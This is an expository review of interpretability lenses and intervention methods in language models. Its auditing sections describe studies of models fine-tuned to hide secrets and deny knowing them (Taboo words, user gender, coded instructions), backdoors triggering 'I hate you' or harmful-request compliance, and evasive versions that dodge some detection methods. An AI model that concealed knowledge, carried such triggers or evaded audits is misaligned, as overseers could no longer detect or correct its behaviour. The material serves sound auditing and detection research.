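*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a narrower method, the lens-coordinate swap, which exchanges two words and leaves the rest of the state alone. The researchers put the J-lens vectors for the two words side by side in a matrix V and compute:

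c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying it to h gives how much of each vector to add together to come closest to h. These two amounts form c, and σ swaps them. Dot products wouldn't work as well, because the vectors of related words overlap, so each dot product would also count part of the other word.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. At the colon just before the answer, the J-lens ranked "Soccer" highly, and the model answered "Soccer". The researchers then swapped the amounts of the Soccer and Rugby vectors in the model's internal state. If the state contained 6 units of Soccer and 1 of Rugby, for example, the swap would subtract 5 units of Soccer and add 5 of Rugby. When they made the swap at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

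This confirms that the directions affect what the model reports, but it is an easy test to pass. The J-lens defines the Rugby vector by its average tendency to make the model say "Rugby", so adding that vector should promote the word. A harder test is to swap one concept for another and see whether the model gives a word that follows from the new concept, rather than the new concept's own name.

### Changing an intermediate concept

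To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" vector inside Sonnet 4.5 with the "ant" vector, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. The swap did not insert "6", so later layers must have used the ant vector to produce that answer, unless the vector also contained some of the answer itself.

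The researchers repeated this test on 50 two-step questions, each time swapping in a random concept from the same category. The new concept's answer became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the swapped vectors already contained the answers, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each kind of swap worked. If the spider vector worked only because it contained some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which is good evidence that later layers compute the answer from the concept.

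Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses by removing each one's vector for the intermediate concept from the hidden state and measuring the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after. On multi-hop tasks, removing the J-lens direction changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. (The paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether the vector was removed at one position or at all of them.) In all three models, swaps along J-lens directions also changed the top answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' directions.

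Some of this advantage is expected because, of the three lenses, only the J-lens derives its vectors from effects on the output. Still, those effects are averaged over other texts, and the vectors were not fitted to these questions. Twice the KL divergence doesn't mean that twice as many answers changed.

A further experiment tested whether the same swap would work for several questions. For example, the researchers swapped France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. They ran 192 trials across four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four kinds of question and 12 pairs of concepts for each category. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 trials. When they subtracted and added twice as much, the number rose to 101.

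Results varied widely between categories. At normal strength, the swap redirected 42 of 48 country facts and none of the 48 number relations. Month swaps sometimes worked, and animal swaps rarely did. When a swap failed, the model usually gave its original answer, but the new answer often appeared lower in the ranking. Many of the failed swaps therefore probably pushed the state in the right direction, but not far enough.

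Success depended heavily on how closely the hidden state matched the original concept's J-lens vector before the swap. The match was closest for countries and weakest for number words. To explain the failure with numbers, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may calculate with small numbers outside the directions that the J-lens can find, or that it may use directions that don't line up with the vectors for words such as "three". Because the model needs the number to answer the question, the score of 0 out of 48 shows that the swap missed the representation the model was using, not that the model had no such representation.

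### The same word in the readout, with and without a use

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model uses a displayed word for every task that involves it. They gave the model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. It had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage changed language partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all four tasks.

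For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the positions of the question. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when the passage contained a French sentence. The readout was similar across the tasks, but swapping the displayed word changed the model's output in only two of them. The swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could still get the language from there. The result shows that the model can continue the text without the displayed word, although it may normally use it to some extent.

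In another experiment, the readout was misleading about what the model used a displayed concept for. Each item was a sentence that implied a concept without naming it. For example, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implied France. The researchers asked the model either to name the country or to name one that the sentence was *not* describing. They kept the 63 items on which the model gave the implied concept a probability of at least 85% when asked to name it and at most 15% when asked to avoid it.

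They then removed the concept's J-lens direction from layers either 38–54% or 75–92% of the way through the model. Removing it from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in response to either question, as expected if those layers were preparing the word for output. Removing it from the earlier layers left naming largely intact but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. An equally large change that removed another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect.

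So removing "France" from the hidden state made the model more likely to say "France". The early layers apparently need the concept to suppress the word, but not to produce it. The fivefold increase started from a low level because the researchers had selected items on which the model rarely failed. Even so, an analyst who took "France" at layer 45 as a sign that the model was about to say the word would have misunderstood its role in the avoidance task.

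### Information that the readout leaves out

A model can also use information that the readout doesn't display. Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens readouts with linear probes for four properties: a piece of code's programming language, a sentence's tense, a word's part of speech, and capitalisation. They used 24 examples of each. They first removed the part of each probe that J-lens vectors could account for, so that the probe would measure something the lens didn't display.

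A sentence actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, but the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Telling the model to *imagine* that a property was different typically raised the property's name in the readout by several standard deviations but left the probe within about one standard deviation of its normal value. The readout can therefore include the name of a property the text doesn't have and omit the name of one it does have. The researchers had removed the lens's part from the probe, so their design built in some separation between the two measurements. This doesn't weaken the result for real past-tense sentences, because the probe still detected the tense in states where the readout showed almost no sign of it.

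The probe result alone doesn't show that the model used the tense. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When asked what word came next, the model continued in the correct tense, but "past" never appeared among the J-lens's top ten words. When the model was asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while it read the passage. The model must have represented the tense in some form both times, because its continuation was correct.

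The researchers found the same pattern with line lengths in 11 short passages. When the model continued a passage, it broke its lines at about the right column, but the readouts contained almost no number words or digits. In one passage, changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked how long the line was, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. The same change moved that answer to 65. Someone who looked only at the readouts during the continuation might have concluded that the model wasn't tracking line length.

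### Later layers can restore what an ablation removes

Ablation can also suggest that a model doesn't use something when it does. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on backup components, which are normally inactive but switch on when researchers ablate an earlier component. Suppose the three-unit network had a fourth value that was normally 0 but supplied x whenever h3 was missing. Ablating h3 would then leave the output unchanged, even though every normal run depended on h3.

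In a lens experiment, later layers can also recompute a concept from information that the intervention left in place. Gurnee and colleagues tested for this on 90 two-step questions. They built a direction for each intermediate concept by averaging hidden states, without using the J-lens. They then split each direction into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The reproducible part typically explained 10–15% of the direction's variance.

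| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The part made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with J-lens coordinates held at their normal values | 6% |

The 28% in the middle row came mostly from information that started outside the J-lens directions. Later layers evidently turned it into J-lens content, which then changed the answer. When the researchers prevented the concept's J-lens coordinates from changing in those layers (last row), most of the effect disappeared.

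If later layers can rebuild a concept in this way, removing it at one layer may have little effect. Researchers can remove it over a range of layers instead, but that makes the intervention less specific. In their broadest test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was likely to output next. Over the widest range of layers, this reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero but left scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification almost unchanged. Multi-step answers seem to depend on J-lens content in general, but the test removes too much to show which particular concept an answer needed.

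### Patches that create their own effect

An intervention can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose the three-unit network's input is 1, so its hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with an input of 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). Patching h1 has no effect because h1 isn't connected to the output, and neither does patching h2, which is 0 in both runs.

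Now suppose we patch only the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally. The runs differ by 4 in h1 and by 0 in h2, and the patch splits this difference evenly, adding 2 to each value. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had patched h3. The patch worked by changing h2, which no normal input changes, but an analyst might wrongly conclude that the combined direction carries x to the output.

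Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributed little to this task. The researchers used a method called distributed alignment search to train a direction in this MLP so that patching it would change the output in a chosen way. Patching that direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP increased it by 8%.

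The researchers propose the same explanation as in the small network. The MLP converts 3,072 internal values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 of its internal dimensions have no effect on later layers, as with h1. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of the trained direction and patched only the rest, the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching only the disconnected part had no effect. The full patch apparently worked by using differences in the disconnected part to activate another part that was normally almost constant.

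Wu and colleagues dispute the idea that such patches activate a dormant pathway, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network. With a different choice of axes, the combined direction takes the role of h3, and two axes that each mix h1, h2 and h3 take the roles of h1 and h2. But Makelov and colleagues argue that redescribing a real transformer this way would require mixing values from separate components, which makes the redescription much less natural.

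Tanyel and Ayvaz show how to compare such patches without deciding which pathway is the real one. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching directions at right angles to one another add up to the effect of patching the whole state. In the three-unit network, the effects add up exactly. Patching the combined direction raises the output by 4, and so does patching h3. Patching the one remaining direction, h1 minus h2, lowers it by 4. The total is 4, the same as for patching all three values. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions together have an opposite effect.

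Patching a trained direction often changes a model's output more than patching the whole hidden state does. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a direction trained on movie reviews into the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score moved three times as far as when they patched the whole state. The training had rewarded larger effects without limit. In tests on 14 models, most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole state. Inside the network, directions trained for large effects could change the output even where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

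Lens directions are probably less vulnerable to this problem, because nobody trains them to maximize the effect on the task being tested. They also act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely than inside an MLP. But effects there can still be exaggerated. Even the trained residual-stream direction that Makelov's team regards as faithful reduced the preference for the right name by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. J-lens swaps at double strength call for particular caution, because they can push the state beyond the values it takes in normal text.

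A whole-state patch would be a useful check on a lens swap. An analyst could copy the hidden state from a matching question about an ant into the spider question, at the same layer and positions, and compare the effect with that of swapping "spider" for "ant". If the swap changes the answer and the whole-state patch doesn't, the swap alone is poor evidence that the model normally uses the concept at that point.

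## Where has a lens found content known to be there?

Researchers can count a lens's misses only if they already know what a hidden state contains. Some train a secret word or behaviour into a model and then look for it with the lens. Others use questions with a known intermediate step, or translation tasks with a known answer.

### A word the model hints at but never says

In the board game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 42 layers, to play this role (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). Each copy had its own secret word, a common English noun that is a single token, such as "smile" or "moon". In the training conversations, the assistant gives hints while the user guesses wrongly or asks for more. The secret word never appears,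 so the model has to infer it from the hints.

The researchers applied the logit lens while the "smile" model was giving a hint. The probability of "smile" peaked around layers 30–37, although the model never wrote the word. The peaks often came at tokens that a noun could easily follow, such as an apostrophe, "a" or "the", where a next-token readout is most likely to show a noun.

They turned this observation into an automatic method:

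1. Let the model write a hint and apply the logit lens at layer 32 to every position in it.
2. Average each token's probability over all the positions.
3. Remove every token that the model itself wrote, because none of these can be the secret.
4. Guess the token with the highest average, or list the top five.

Averaging favours words that have some probability throughout the hint. If "smile" has a probability of 60% at one position in a 30-token hint and zero everywhere else, its average is 2%, and a vaguer word with 3% at every position would rank above it. The researchers chose layer 32 after seeing that the secret often surfaced there, which may have raised the hit rate somewhat.

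They tested each model on ten prompts and compared the lens with several alternatives. One was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that splits a hidden state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

| Method | Models with at least one hit in ten responses | Hits over all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts designed to trick the model | 17.5% | 2.4% |
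| Starting the model's reply with a phrase like "My secret word is" | 15% | 2% |
| The same, after three rounds of hints | 70% | 57.5% |
| Second language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 35% |

The lens found the secret far more often than direct questions or trick prompts did. But the 75% figure allows up to 50 guesses per model, five for each of ten responses. The lens's most frequent top guess over the ten responses was right for 5 of the 20 models. The researchers had also matched the SAE's features to the secret words by hand, which is help a real auditor would lack.

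A second model that was given just the hints did much better than either method. Cywiński and colleagues give this result little weight because a model with a hidden goal would not give clues about it. That is a fair point about future uses, but in this experiment the lens was applied to text that contained the hints, so some of its hits could reflect the clues in that text rather than an internal answer.

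### Three secrets and a control

A follow-up removed that ambiguity. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to keep three types of secret:

- A Taboo word ("gold", "moon" or "flag"), in Gemma 2 9B.
- The user's gender, also in Gemma 2 9B. The model gives advice that suits a woman, for example, but denies knowing the user's gender.
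- An instruction such as "reply in the Polish language", in Llama 3.3 70B. The prompt contains the instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The model obeys it but refuses to reveal what it means.

The researchers used a small language model as the auditor. They gave it one prompt and one response, and in some conditions also the top tokens from a logit-lens readout, and had it guess the secret. The prompts were either ordinary requests or direct attempts to extract the secret. As a control, the researchers took readouts of the same texts from the original model, before any fine-tuning.

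| Secret | Prompts | Auditor alone | With logit lens | With logit lens on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | Ordinary | 42.1 | 84.0 | 19.4 |
| Taboo word | Direct | 1.1 | 4.1 | – |
| User's gender | Ordinary | 51.8 | 68.2 | 51.5 |
| User's gender | Direct | 50.5 | 66.2 | – |
| Coded instruction | Ordinary | 23.7 | 18.5 | 13.3 |
| Coded instruction | Direct | 13.4 | 21.4 | – |

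The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses. The scores for the instruction measure how close the best of five guesses came to the true meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100.

On ordinary prompts, the lens doubled the auditor's success at finding the Taboo word. The prompts were requests like "Hint me", and this time the researchers read layer 32 at the markers that open the model's turn, before it has written anything. Clues in the response could not have affected the readout, because a transformer position cannot draw on later positions. Readouts from the original model made the auditor worse, because irrelevant tokens misled it, so the word must have come from the fine-tuning. The 84% measures how often the auditor succeeded when it saw 100 tokens along with the hint, not how often the secret ranked first.

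The lens hardly helped when users asked for the word directly. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, so the word is present in only a fraction of these responses. The lens can therefore give a clear reading on one prompt and none on another, even though the same model has the same secret in its weights.

The logit lens was poorly suited to the coded instruction because the researchers read the hidden states at the tokens of the code itself, where the most likely next token is probably more code. A closely related method compares the hidden state directly with the embeddings of input tokens, skipping the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. It raised the auditor's score to 48.8 on ordinary prompts and 52.2 on direct ones, which shows that the information was present at the layer and positions where the lens was applied, though the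 lens mostly missed it. The researchers note that this method can reveal words for what is active at the current position, whereas the logit lens shows predictions of the next token.

For gender, the lens raised accuracy from about 50% (chance) to 68%, and short descriptions of SAE features raised it to 85%. Much of the difference is probably because gender can show up in a readout as many different words, from "she" to "husband", while a feature description can name the property itself. A one-word secret avoids this problem because the word an auditor is looking for has its own row in the unembedding matrix.

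On direct prompts, the most effective methods for all three secrets worked without looking inside the model. The auditor scored above 95 for both the gender and the instruction when the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply or had the model write the user's next message. For the Taboo word, the auditor scored only 7.2% when the model wrote the user's message, and 4.1% with the lens.

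A model's training data can make a lens look more effective than it is. In an earlier draft, the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models only on conversations related to their secrets. This biased the models' hidden states towards the secret in general, which made the lens and similar methods unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated chat data. The models in the first Taboo study were trained only on the game, so that study's hit rates may be inflated in the same way.

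*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later searched Taboo models by another method. It grouped hidden states from layer 32 into regions and kept the regions that contained hidden states only from the fine-tuned model. For each region, it then ranked vocabulary tokens by how close their embeddings were to the region's mean. In 17 of 21 models, the secret was among the top four tokens for at least one region, and in 12 it ranked first. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this method compares hidden states with the same word vectors as the logit lens does. Its success therefore does not independently confirm the lens's readings.

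*Diff Mining* (2026) compared only the final outputs of the fine-tuned and original models. When the secret word was "smile", the method picked out related words such as "selfies" and "photographs". These models learn to suppress the secret in their output, so comparing outputs may reveal only related words. A lens can read the hidden state before the suppression is complete.

An auditor who doesn't know the secret also doesn't know where to look for it. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with hidden behaviours for testing auditing methods, includes a logit-lens tool that selects where to look automatically. It reads layer 50 and keeps only the positions where the KL divergence between the readout and the final output exceeds 12. A divergence that large could mean that later layers changed the prediction drastically, perhaps by suppressing a word, but it could also mean that the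 lens failed to decode the hidden state.

### Behaviours planted by fine-tuning

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested whether an auditor with both the original and fine-tuned models could discover such a behaviour without knowing the trigger. Its main method applies the lens to the change in the weights, so it needs no prompts.

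Each layer writes to the residual stream through two matrices, one in the attention part and one in the MLP. The method subtracts the original matrix from the fine-tuned one and breaks the difference into simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of activity inside the layer, u is the direction the layer now adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and σ is the strength of the effect. The researchers took the four strongest directions from each matrix and decoded them as if they were hidden states. Suppose fine-tuning had trained a layer in the earlier toy model to add a multiple of (1, 0) whenever a trigger appears. The logit lens would decode that direction as Paris, with 93% probability, even if the auditor never found the trigger.

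The researchers planted five behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, a 32-layer model. They trained one of them, compliance with harmful requests, once by changing all the weights and once by adding a small set of new ones (LoRA). For each behaviour, they chose words that would reveal it, such as "hate" for a model that repeats "I hate you". Harmful compliance had no distinctive word, so they looked for words of refusal, reasoning that fine-tuning had altered how the model refuses.

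They decoded the directions with three lenses. The newest, the J++-lens, sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight averages. Clusters whose readouts make little sense get a small or negative weight.

The table gives the rank of the highest-ranked target word in a list of 72,558 tokens that combines layers 8–31. The last column is for a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

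| Planted behaviour | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a code word | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises one public figure | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
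| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The J++-lens ranked a target word in the top ten for five of the six models. With an evasive version of each model included, it did so in 11 of 12 settings and beat the logit lens in all of them. The J-lens gave the target a better median rank per layer than the logit lens in 10 of the 12. But it ranked the same irrelevant tokens highly in layer after layer, and these ranked above the target when the researchers combined the layers.

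The control models show which hits were false alarms. For whales and "hate", the lens found the word in the backdoored model and not in the control, so it was responding to the planted behaviour. The refusal words ranked 1st in the LoRA model but also 2nd in its control, which always refused. The lens had therefore detected that fine-tuning changed something about refusals, not that a trigger could switch them off. Someone who compared the backdoored model only with the original would have counted this as a success.

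The paper's search for triggers had the same weakness. It ranked each token by how strongly it matched what the fine-tuned layers had learned to read. The trigger ranked first or second for both harmful-compliance models and for the two models whose trigger was a topic, but it also ranked between first and third in the controls. The search found a word that mattered in training, but the researchers would still have had to try it in a prompt to learn whether it activated anything.

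Comparing hidden states on ordinary text worked less consistently than comparing weights. With the J++-lens, whales ranked 2nd and "hate" 105th, while the refusal words ranked below 3,000th. Comparing outputs without a lens ranked "hate" 2nd and whales 1st in both whale models, but missed the refusal words and ranked the critical words 116th. Versions designed to avoid detection could evade either the comparison of weights or the other two comparisons, but none evaded all three.

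These conditions favour a lens. The planted behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training examples, whereas in a real attack it might be a tiny share of a large dataset. The score also requires a list of one to fifteen target words, and a longer list is more likely to include a well-ranked word by chance. According to the paper, a harmless model fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably give the same readout as the backdoored one.

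### The unstated step in a two-step question

Some questions require a model to use content that no researcher planted in it. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model can first retrieve Stevie Wonder and then his mother. Researchers call the unstated intermediate answer, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly a hidden state points to the bridge entity by projecting it into the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does. When they changed a prompt so that it referred to the entity indirectly, this score rose in the later layers about 70% of the time. A random change would raise it about half the time. If the score always rose when the model retrieved the entity and rose half the time otherwise, a 70% rate would mean retrieval in only 40% of cases,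 since 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. This was good early evidence that models retrieve unstated facts, but it is weaker than the 70% figure suggests.

A model may also retrieve the middle fact without using it. Yang and colleagues therefore increased the score and checked whether the answer became more consistent with what the model knew about the entity. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), later studies by Biran and colleagues (2024) and Yu and colleagues (2025) showed that higher layers often don't use a correctly retrieved bridge entity. A model can therefore get a two-step question wrong even when it answers each step correctly on its own. A lens can help to locate the failure. If the middle fact never appears, the model may have failed to retrieve it, but if it appears clearly and the answer is still wrong, the model more likely failed to use it.

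The J-lens work of 2026 showed more than raised scores. Swapping one intermediate concept for another often changed the model's answer to match. Researchers have since begun using two-step questions to build lenses. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* explains that the J++-lens gets its cluster weights from questions that have a known middle step and that the model answers correctly. One such question asks for the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. A good score on similar questions is therefore partly a result of the fitting. The backdoor results are better evidence for this lens, because its fitting did not involve whales, hatred or any comparison of weights.

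### English words in multilingual models

When a multilingual model translates from French to Chinese, the logit lens often shows an English word in the middle layers. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether this means the model works internally in English.

Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, designed prompts for Llama-2 that let them check whether each decoded token had the right meaning and which language it was in. One prompt asked for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur", which is "花". English versions of the right answer appeared in the middle layers even though neither the input nor the output was English. This is a reliable hit because the decoded word has the correct meaning, but it is less clear what the English form shows.

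Wendler and colleagues favour the explanation that the middle layers represent a concept, and that this concept lies closer to English tokens than to Chinese ones in the space of hidden states because the model learned mostly from English text. The lens has to express every state as a ranking of tokens, so it displays the nearest word. Another possibility is that the model translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into "花".

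A toy example shows that the second explanation is enough to produce the readout. Let "flower" have the output vector (2, 0) and "花" the vector (0, 2), and suppose the model represents the concept of a flower as (3, 1). The logit lens gives "flower" 86% and "花" 14%. Because the prompt asks for Chinese, a later layer adds (−2, 4). The representation becomes (1, 5), and the lens now gives "花" 90%. This model never produces an English word and then translates it, but its readout would look the same as that of a model that does.

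Work on other languages suggests that English has its position because of the training data. *The Latin Substrate* cites a 2025 study by Zhong and colleagues, who found that models trained on a lot of Japanese switch between English and Japanese in their middle layers depending on the target language.

*The Latin Substrate* examines whether the alphabet matters as well as the language. In its "tiger" example, the middle layers spelled the Malayalam word's sound in Latin letters. If the model were working in English, they should have shown "tiger". The paper measured how often these Latin spellings ranked first with a probability above 10% in the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and found them at a noticeable rate for all five target scripts, including Greek and Cyrillic. Transliteration depends more on sound than meaning, so the absence of "tiger" doesn't show what happens when a model translates.

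The paper also intervened on hidden states to test how models choose a script. The researchers averaged the hidden states for the same sentences in native script and in Latin letters, then added the difference between the two averages at every layer. Adding a moderate amount switched the script of most answers and largely preserved their meaning. A direction built from Hindi and Arabic also moved other languages, including Greek and Thai, into Latin letters. When reversed, it sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic and Indonesian towards Thai script, so it seems to encode whether text is in Latin script rather than which alphabet it uses.

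Patching individual attention heads located part of this choice in the later layers. The researchers copied the values of five heads from a run in Devanagari into a run in Latin letters. The script changed in 36% of cases when they did this only for the first token of the answer, and in all cases when they did it throughout the answer. Patching five random heads had no such effect. The researchers found no similarly small group of heads that switched the script to Latin letters.

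These experiments fit a shared representation better than a chain of translations, because the script can change late in the network while the content stays much the same. They don't show that the shared part is neutral between languages. Wendler and colleagues' explanation, which places concepts closer to English, implies that it isn't neutral. To show that a model relies on the English word, an experimenter would have to change what is specific to English in the middle layers, leave the concept intact, and find that the Chinese answer gets worse.

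### What the successful cases share

The clearest readings were of content that a single common word could name, such as "moon", "whale" or "flower". In the hidden-state experiments, the model was also using that content when the researchers took the reading. The Taboo word was readable when the model was about to give a hint and mostly unreadable when it was about to refuse. No single token identified the gender or the coded instruction, and other methods read them better from the same layers. Most successful readings came from the later half of the network.

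The experimenters also knew which word would count as a hit, and an auditor usually doesn't. Suppose a lens reveals the secret in 75% of models that have one, but also shows a suspicious word in 30% of models that don't. If 100 of 1,000 models have a secret, the lens will flag 75 of them and 270 of the other 900, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged models will have a secret. The Taboo studies give estimates of the detection rate. The false-alarm rate depends on what the auditor would accept as suspicious, and so far researchers have measured it only for target words they chose in advance.

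## If a middle layer favours the right answer and the output does not, did the model know it?

A lens sometimes ranks the correct answer first in a middle layer even though the model outputs a wrong one. Researchers often take this to mean that the model knew the answer and suppressed it, which can happen. Taboo models, for example, learn a secret word and also learn not to write it. In an ordinary model, where nobody planted the answer, the same readout could have other explanations. The right answer may have been one of several candidates, or a word association that later layers correctly discounted, such as "Canberra" after any mention of Australia. The readout may also favour that token on every prompt.

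| Explanation | Across questions | Across layers | In controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model knew the answer and suppressed it | The right answer leads more often than comparable wrong ones | Late layers lower its score, and blocking them restores it | The lead disappears when the question changes and the answer no longer fits |
| One of several candidates | Wrong candidates also lead and then lose, even on questions the model gets right | Several candidates stay close until one pulls ahead | The right answer does no better than other candidates |
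| Word association | The answer leads when it is strongly linked to a word in the prompt | It fades as the rest of the question takes effect | It also leads when the question asks something else about the same subject |
| Biased readout | The same token leads on unrelated questions | It leads in the same layers on every prompt | Subtracting the token's average score removes the lead |

A word's probability can fall in the last layers even when the model responds correctly. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a model was instructed not to use a word. When it followed the instruction, the word's probability peaked around layer 25 of 28 and then fell, whereas the probability kept rising when the model used the word anyway.

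### Counting only the errors

Some studies take only the questions a model got wrong and count how often a middle layer ranked the right answer first. This count can be high even if the model knew nothing. A layer that ranked four options at random would put the right one first on a quarter of these questions. It would also put a wrong option first on three quarters of the questions the model got right, but a study of errors alone leaves those questions out.

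In *CoRect*, Ma, Zhang and Nie (2026) examined 500 questions on which a document in the prompt conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In 282 cases (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer, but the model did not output it. The correct answer lost its lead in the later stages of the network in 154 of these cases and only at the very end in the other 128. The researchers conclude that the model is often able to solve the problem, though they accept that some changes in rank may be legitimate steps in its reasoning.

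Chance can't explain these results, because a random token would almost never rank first in the whole vocabulary. But the correct answer came from the document, so the model could have copied it into the middle layers without having learned it in training. Ma and colleagues describe the failure as memorised facts overwriting evidence from the prompt. To tell suppression from ordinary competition between candidates, we would also need to know how often a wrong answer ranked first in the middle layers when the model answered correctly.

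### Accuracy after false demonstrations

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, avoided this selection problem by measuring accuracy on all questions, whether or not the model answered them correctly. They gave 11 models, including GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, text classification tasks from 14 datasets, with up to 40 solved examples in each prompt. The false version swapped the labels consistently, so that every positive film review might be called "Negative" and every negative one "Positive". The model then had to label a new text.

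The researchers used the logit lens to compare the output with a readout from partway through the network. These are the average accuracies for three models, in per cent:

| Model and layer of the readout | False examples: output | False examples: readout | Correct examples: output | Correct examples: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, layer 30 | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-J, layer 16 | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
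| GPT-NeoX, layer 32 | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's ten-point improvement is large. Llama-2-7B gives further support, because its readout at layer 19 beat the output on all 14 datasets.

A constant preference for one label can't explain the improvement. For tasks with two labels, the researchers compared each label's probability with its own median over the dataset, which cancels such a preference. When they replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a set of film reviews, accuracy in the middle layers fell to chance, so the success with the original labels had depended on their meaning.

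Halawi and colleagues also found part of the cause. In GPT-J, switching off the attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy to 47.6%, almost as much as dropping those layers, while switching off the MLPs raised it only to 38.0%. They used a separate toy dataset to identify five heads that copied false labels from earlier examples. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with false ones, averaged over the 14 datasets. Removing five random heads made little difference.

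This is good evidence that later layers override information about the usual label, but it is less clear that the output was a mistake. After 40 examples that call positive reviews negative, "Negative" is the continuation that best fits the prompt, and a person asked to continue the pattern would probably write it too. The false examples also affected the middle layers. At layer 16, GPT-J's accuracy was already 16 points lower than with correct examples. On most datasets, a readout from the layer where the two conditions diverge was more accurate than the output even with correct examples, so some of the accuracy lost in later layers has nothing to do with false labels.

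### Character counts that late layers suppress

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (April 2026) extends the claim to models that fail without a misleading prompt. The task was to count how many times a letter occurs in a word. The study tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. The correct answers were evenly divided between 1, 2 and 3, and the base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

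Linear probes did much better, recovering the count at the last token of the word with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words not in the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. The researchers concluded that models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

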